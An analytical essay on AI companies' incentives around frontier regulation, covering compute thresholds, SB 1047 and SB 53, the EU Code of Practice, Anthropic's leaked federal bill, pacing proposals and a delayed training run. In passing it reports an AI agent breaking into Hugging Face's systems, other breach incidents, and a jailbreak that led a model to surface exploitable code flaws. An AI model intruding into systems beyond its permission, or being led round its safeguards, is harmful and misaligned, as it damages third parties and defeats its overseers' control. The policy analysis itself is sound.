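A leader should usually prefer a threshold with fixed duties, because these cost it little and burden smaller rivals more. It should resist a cap fixed in FLOP, because rivals can catch up while the cap holds it back. Under the odds in Gan's race, a leader one year ahead of a single rival has a 71 percent chance of winning, and a cap that erased its lead would reduce this to 50 percent. A leader that believes the danger is severe should instead support a limit that slows every developer equally and preserves its lead. It should also want strong inspection and high penalties, because a company that plans to obey gains when its rivals cannot cheat. If it has the largest safety team, it may also favor a hybrid that raises the cap for developers with an approved safety case.

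Under a fixed cap, a follower gains what the leader loses. In the same two-firm race, the follower's chance of winning rises from 29 to 50 percent. If the prize is worth $100 billion, the cap is therefore worth $21 billion to the follower, not counting any gain in safety. A follower that is good at getting more from each FLOP benefits most. One that hopes to overtake the leader by building a much larger cluster should prefer a threshold or a charge, because either would let it do so.

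A newcomer should want a threshold high enough to exempt it. If it is covered anyway, a charge that rises with compute would cost it less than fixed duties ($2 million instead of $5 million in the table). A cap well above the compute it uses costs it nothing at first and restrains its larger rivals, but investors may be less willing to fund a company that the law forbids to grow past a certain size. Large entry fees and expensive compulsory audits would hurt a newcomer most, even if its model is safe.

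An open-weight developer, which publishes its model's parameters, will probably prefer to pay a charge or complete a set of tests before release, because afterwards it cannot withdraw the model, screen users or restore removed safeguards. For the same reason, it will probably resist refundable deposits, duties to monitor use and liability for what others do with the model. It has reason to favor rules for the companies that adapt its model, since those rules would shift the cost of safety to those companies.

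Gan's model also provides an argument for openness. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that the best common rule would set. A single open-weight developer can't bring this about, because it helps its rivals while they keep their own findings secret. That developer might gain from a law requiring every laboratory to publish, but the leading laboratory would lose its advantage and would probably oppose the law. The argument leaves out foreign rivals and people who would misuse the published findings.

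## Which designs AI companies have accepted and opposed

Companies' choices since 2024 fit some of these predictions. The largest developers mostly accepted requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and most of them fought a bill that exposed them to large damages. By late 2026, several of their chief executives were asking for slower AI development, which few people would have predicted from their earlier lobbying.

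### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Meta objected to holding open-weight developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

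In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill by dropping a proposed state agency and removing penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet led to harm. The legislature made many of these changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain.

The change to the penalties greatly weakened deterrence. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, the expected first fine was $1 million because a fine required harm or an imminent threat. Without that condition, the expected fine would have been about $20 million, enough to deter a developer from skipping a $5 million test.

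California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for selecting models by cost and size, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which still selects models by size.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
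| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | Not included |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not included |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Damages sought by the state | Yes | Not included |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or the EU. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. After it became law, OpenAI welcomed the path it created towards harmonised federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

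The second bill therefore kept the feature that the governor had criticised and dropped most of those that companies had fought. Lobbying is probably part of the reason, but not all of it, since the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto also recommended starting with transparency.

As far as the public record shows, SB 53 has changed companies' legal obligations more than their behavior. Amodei had argued for a similar federal law in June 2025. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wrote that Anthropic already published its safety policies and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones. He wanted a law because companies might lose the incentive to keep disclosing as their models became more powerful. Such a law can be useful even if no company changes its behavior when it takes effect, but the benefit is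 hard to observe until a company wants to stop disclosing.

In an early dispute under SB 53, The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Under the law, a company that breaks its framework risks a fine, not just an accusation of breaking a promise. That risk also gives companies a reason to write their frameworks loosely.

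Mowshowitz, in a December response to Amodei, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He sees this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A less suspicious reading is that companies want to make some promises they can't be fined for breaking. Either way, a company may not base its decisions on the document that is legally enforceable.

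The law also did not cover the best-known incident of 2026, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam McCandlish attributes this to the law's reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold, according to IT之家. Mowshowitz, in a response to Anthropic's draft federal bill, instead blames the requirement of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which the draft copied from California law. If both are right, lowering the compute threshold alone would not have been enough to cover the incident.

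### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds every developer that sells in the EU, but developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, an option California did not offer. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing gives developers more legal certainty and less paperwork. Those that refuse must convince the Commission by other means that they comply.

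| Choice by August 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI's choice is the most informative because, unlike a refusal of the whole code, it shows which part the company opposed. xAI accepted the duties on catastrophic risk but objected to the copyright chapter, so its objection to the code was not mainly about safety.

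Signing did not ensure that a company would report incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the Act does not clearly define a reportable incident. Both incidents also happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. Companies' conduct since then will be a fairer test of the Act, though a vague definition would still let a company decide in good faith not to report.

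### From transparency to pacing

The regulation Anthropic asked for became much stricter within a year. In 2025, its CEO, Amodei, proposed disclosure rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted President Trump's executive order to go further and require tests for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI was advancing very quickly while legislation moved very slowly.

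In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies went further, signing the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not speak for their employers, and building the tools would not commit anyone to using them.

In September, Amodei proposed that companies themselves slow down. Alberto describes three stages of the plan in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk expressed support, and Altman also agreed to admit evaluators. Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve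 American dominance.

The firms accepted the principle of pacing, but the two governments best placed to enforce it refused. In that situation, a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown. Admitting evaluators is better evidence of what a company will accept, because it has to give up more to do so.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then took back $25 million.

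### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* called the bill similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, publicly answered the bill's critics. The table summarises the exchange as Mowshowitz reproduces it.

| Issue | Critics' objection | Cimino's answer |
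|---|---|---|
| Overriding state laws | The federal standard is too weak to justify it | The override should be narrow, and Anthropic will revise the wording |
| Blocking a model | The government must first persuade a court, although some harms cannot be undone | The power is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but the bar must not be too high to use |
| Definition of catastrophe | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is too high | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
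| Lessons from the summer's incidents | The draft barely reflects them | It lets a court halt internal use and requires reports when a model breaks containment |

The most important dispute is over blocking models. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. Cimino compares the draft's court procedure to how the law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replies that those dangers are ordinary, and that even workplace-safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notice. Another weakness of the draft is that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory would supply most of the government's evidence. If that evaluator missed the danger, officials would have little to show the judge. Cimino said Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the evaluator most likely to approve its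 model.

The draft was also a bargaining document. Cimino said that it omitted some things Anthropic wants in law, and that some members of Congress will not vote for a bill unless it limits state regulation. This is a reasonable account of how Congress works, but a company's opening offer tends to set the upper limit of what legislators think it will accept, so what a weak offer gives up can matter more than the votes it gains.

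On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Developers must assess the risks when they begin training or internally using a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or outside bodies it approves, must test and audit models, and officials can block training, internal use or release.
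- Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
- A much more capable model may not help improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
- Officials can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei also wanted federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability. Both positions address some of the objections to the October draft.

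Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the first three principles and the waiting period, but would rather cap research compute than block models that reach a capability without matching safety. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a rule for them that a determined company couldn't easily game.

OpenAI's alternative, the limits on pretraining loss described earlier, would leave more decisions to the companies because, in Kaplan's account, each laboratory would adopt the limits for itself. Neither company's proposal includes a charge on compute or a cap measured in FLOP. That fits the earlier prediction that leading developers would resist both, but it could also be because the companies sincerely believe that compute is a poor measure.

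### The 10^25 line and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, has criticized Anthropic's proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the costs it would impose on smaller developers. He wrote in October that some ideas in the leaked bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that the threshold is about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, that smaller developers would have to pay to comply with rules written with those models in mind, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

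McCandlish defended the lower threshold four days later. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might cover more Anthropic models than models from most other developers. Publishing its compute figures also put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

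This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic chose the number to suit itself. Suppose Anthropic can train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rival needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train an equivalent one. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only the rival's model. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover both and remove Anthropic's advantage. The disclosure also weakens Sacks's comparison with 10^27, since most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

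McCandlish's point that more Claude models would be covered is a weaker answer to the claim about small firms. A company that already has a compliance department can add another model fairly cheaply, while a newcomer has to build the department. Sacks could therefore be right that the rules would burden a newcomer more, even if McCandlish is also right.

Most startups would be exempt if the law kept the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal. At the round price used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $10 million, so any company large enough to meet those tests could afford one. The tests would therefore provide most of the protection for small firms, and Sacks's warning would come true only for companies that grew past them or if Congress removed them.

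Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes Sacks making the wider charge that Anthropic is running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei and Hassabis supported the idea of an industry body that would test models before release, which Sacks attacked in August 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compared it to a driver-licensing office, with models waiting in a queue while China moved ahead.

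Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who fears that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside evaluators would come from a network of safety organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

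Defenders reply that Anthropic is sincere. Albergotti, who calls the capture story convenient for people who want faster development, concludes that Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark are not faking their concern. Anthropic's positions also fit poorly with a plan to protect itself. Amodei rejects letting companies use compliance with the rules as a defence in court, which a company seeking protection from liability would ask for. Anthropic also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, which would not suit a company seeking one easily influenced national regulator.

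A company that sincerely worries about AI's dangers can still propose rules that favor it, because people naturally propose the precautions they already know how to take, and those are cheapest for them. A provision is better judged by its effect on new companies entering the market than by its supporters' sincerity. A testing queue would hurt a startup with one product more than a company with twenty. Extra safety duties that apply only above $5 billion in revenue would burden large companies more than startups.

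The complaint about evaluators was a stronger objection to the October draft than to the November principles, which call for government testers or third parties with a government license. A license would not remove old friendships, but it would give someone other than the laboratory a say in who tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a different limit on independence. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers must take much of the assessment on trust. A government evaluator could act on the same evidence without publishing it.

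### Intervention without an agreed rule

On 12 June 2026, while companies and legislators argued over regulatory designs, the US government acted without one and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that officials blamed a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that they had learned about from Amazon. They complained that when they called Amodei, he explained why a shutdown was unnecessary instead of ordering one.

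The jailbreak was a request for Fable to fix a piece of code. The model found security flaws in the code, which an attacker could exploit. Mowshowitz argues that older models found the same flaws and that the government's demand to fix the jailbreak was impossible to meet, because a model that can repair code must be able to find the code's weaknesses. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the order. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

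No FLOP count, published test or deadline governed either decision. The episode shows that a government can act quickly without a statute, and that it can act on weak evidence. Developers could not have planned for it, and companies abroad that relied on the models had no warning.

It also changes the comparison a company makes when deciding whether to support a law. Suppose a developer faces a 20 percent chance each year of a surprise shutdown that would cost it $2 billion, and a statute with clear procedures would cut that chance to 5 percent. The statute would save the developer an expected $300 million a year, so the developer would gain from it even if compliance cost $200 million and the law made nobody safer. Anthropic published its June proposals two days before the shutdown, so they were not a reaction to it, but the October draft's requirement for a court order may well have been.

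### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic has also delayed a training run without a law requiring it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

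Mynavi News reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic continued smaller research projects. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. Safety and security research is exempt.

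The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these steps buy. The table gives the median delays that Lifland reports.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, used throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining is estimated to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic keeps doing research in the meantime, and pretraining is only one source of progress.

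A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new generation of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait would add much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing could provide, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which a real law might not achieve.

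The estimate of two to three days measures only lost time, not the value of making the next model safer and harder to steal, which was the purpose of the delay. If the security work prevented even one theft of the parameters, it could be worth far more than a few days, but nobody outside the company can yet judge whether it did.

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches doubts the delay for that reason. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and only it will decide when the work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its share prospectus, that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month. Meanwhile, it released new products in September and November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus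 carries legal risk.

The delay was therefore probably real and, by Amodei's account, hurt the company, but it did little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. This is possible because one company can fall behind its rivals without much slowing the field as a whole.

### What a company's support says about a rule

A company may support a rule because the rule is sound, because it burdens rivals more, or because it requires nothing new of the company. All three reasons can apply to the same rule, but companies will usually give only the first in public.

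A company's support for a rule is stronger evidence that the rule is sound when the rule would cost the company a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all proposed rules are sound. If a company supports 60 percent of the sound rules and 50 percent of the others, its support raises the chance that a rule is sound only from 50 to 55 percent. If, among rules that would cost it a lot, the company supports 30 percent of the sound ones and 5 percent of the others, its support raises the chance from 50 to 86 percent.

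| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is sound | Experts with no stake agree, and the company supports it when it loses by it | Independent support for transparency and outside testing |
| It burdens rivals | Rivals' costs rise more, fewer firms enter, and the company resists changes that would help newcomers | Unclear for the 10^25 line, since total costs and relative burdens point different ways |
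| It requires nothing new | Testing, staffing and release dates stay the same after the law takes effect | Fits much of SB 53 |

Anthropic's support for a mandatory waiting period is stronger evidence that it wants safety than its support for SB 53, because the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days and Anthropic is now trying only 14. But the law would also stop competitors from overtaking Anthropic during the wait, and a company can sincerely want both safety and protection from competitors. The motives for opposing regulation are just as unclear. OpenAI, Google and Meta may have fought SB 1047 because it would have worked, because lawyers could have abused it, or because it would have cost them money without making anyone safer.

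Regulators could learn much more from records that companies now keep private. Confidential FLOP counts would show whether a 10^25 threshold covers more of Anthropic's models than its rivals'. Comparing compliance costs as a share of revenue at large and small developers would test Sacks's claim. To see whether a law changes conduct, an agency could compare the months of testing and the number of delayed releases before and after it takes effect, for models just above and just below the threshold. If testing increases only for the covered models, the law is having an effect. If it increases equally for both groups, the more likely causes are pressure from customers or insurers, or fear of a repeat of the events of June.
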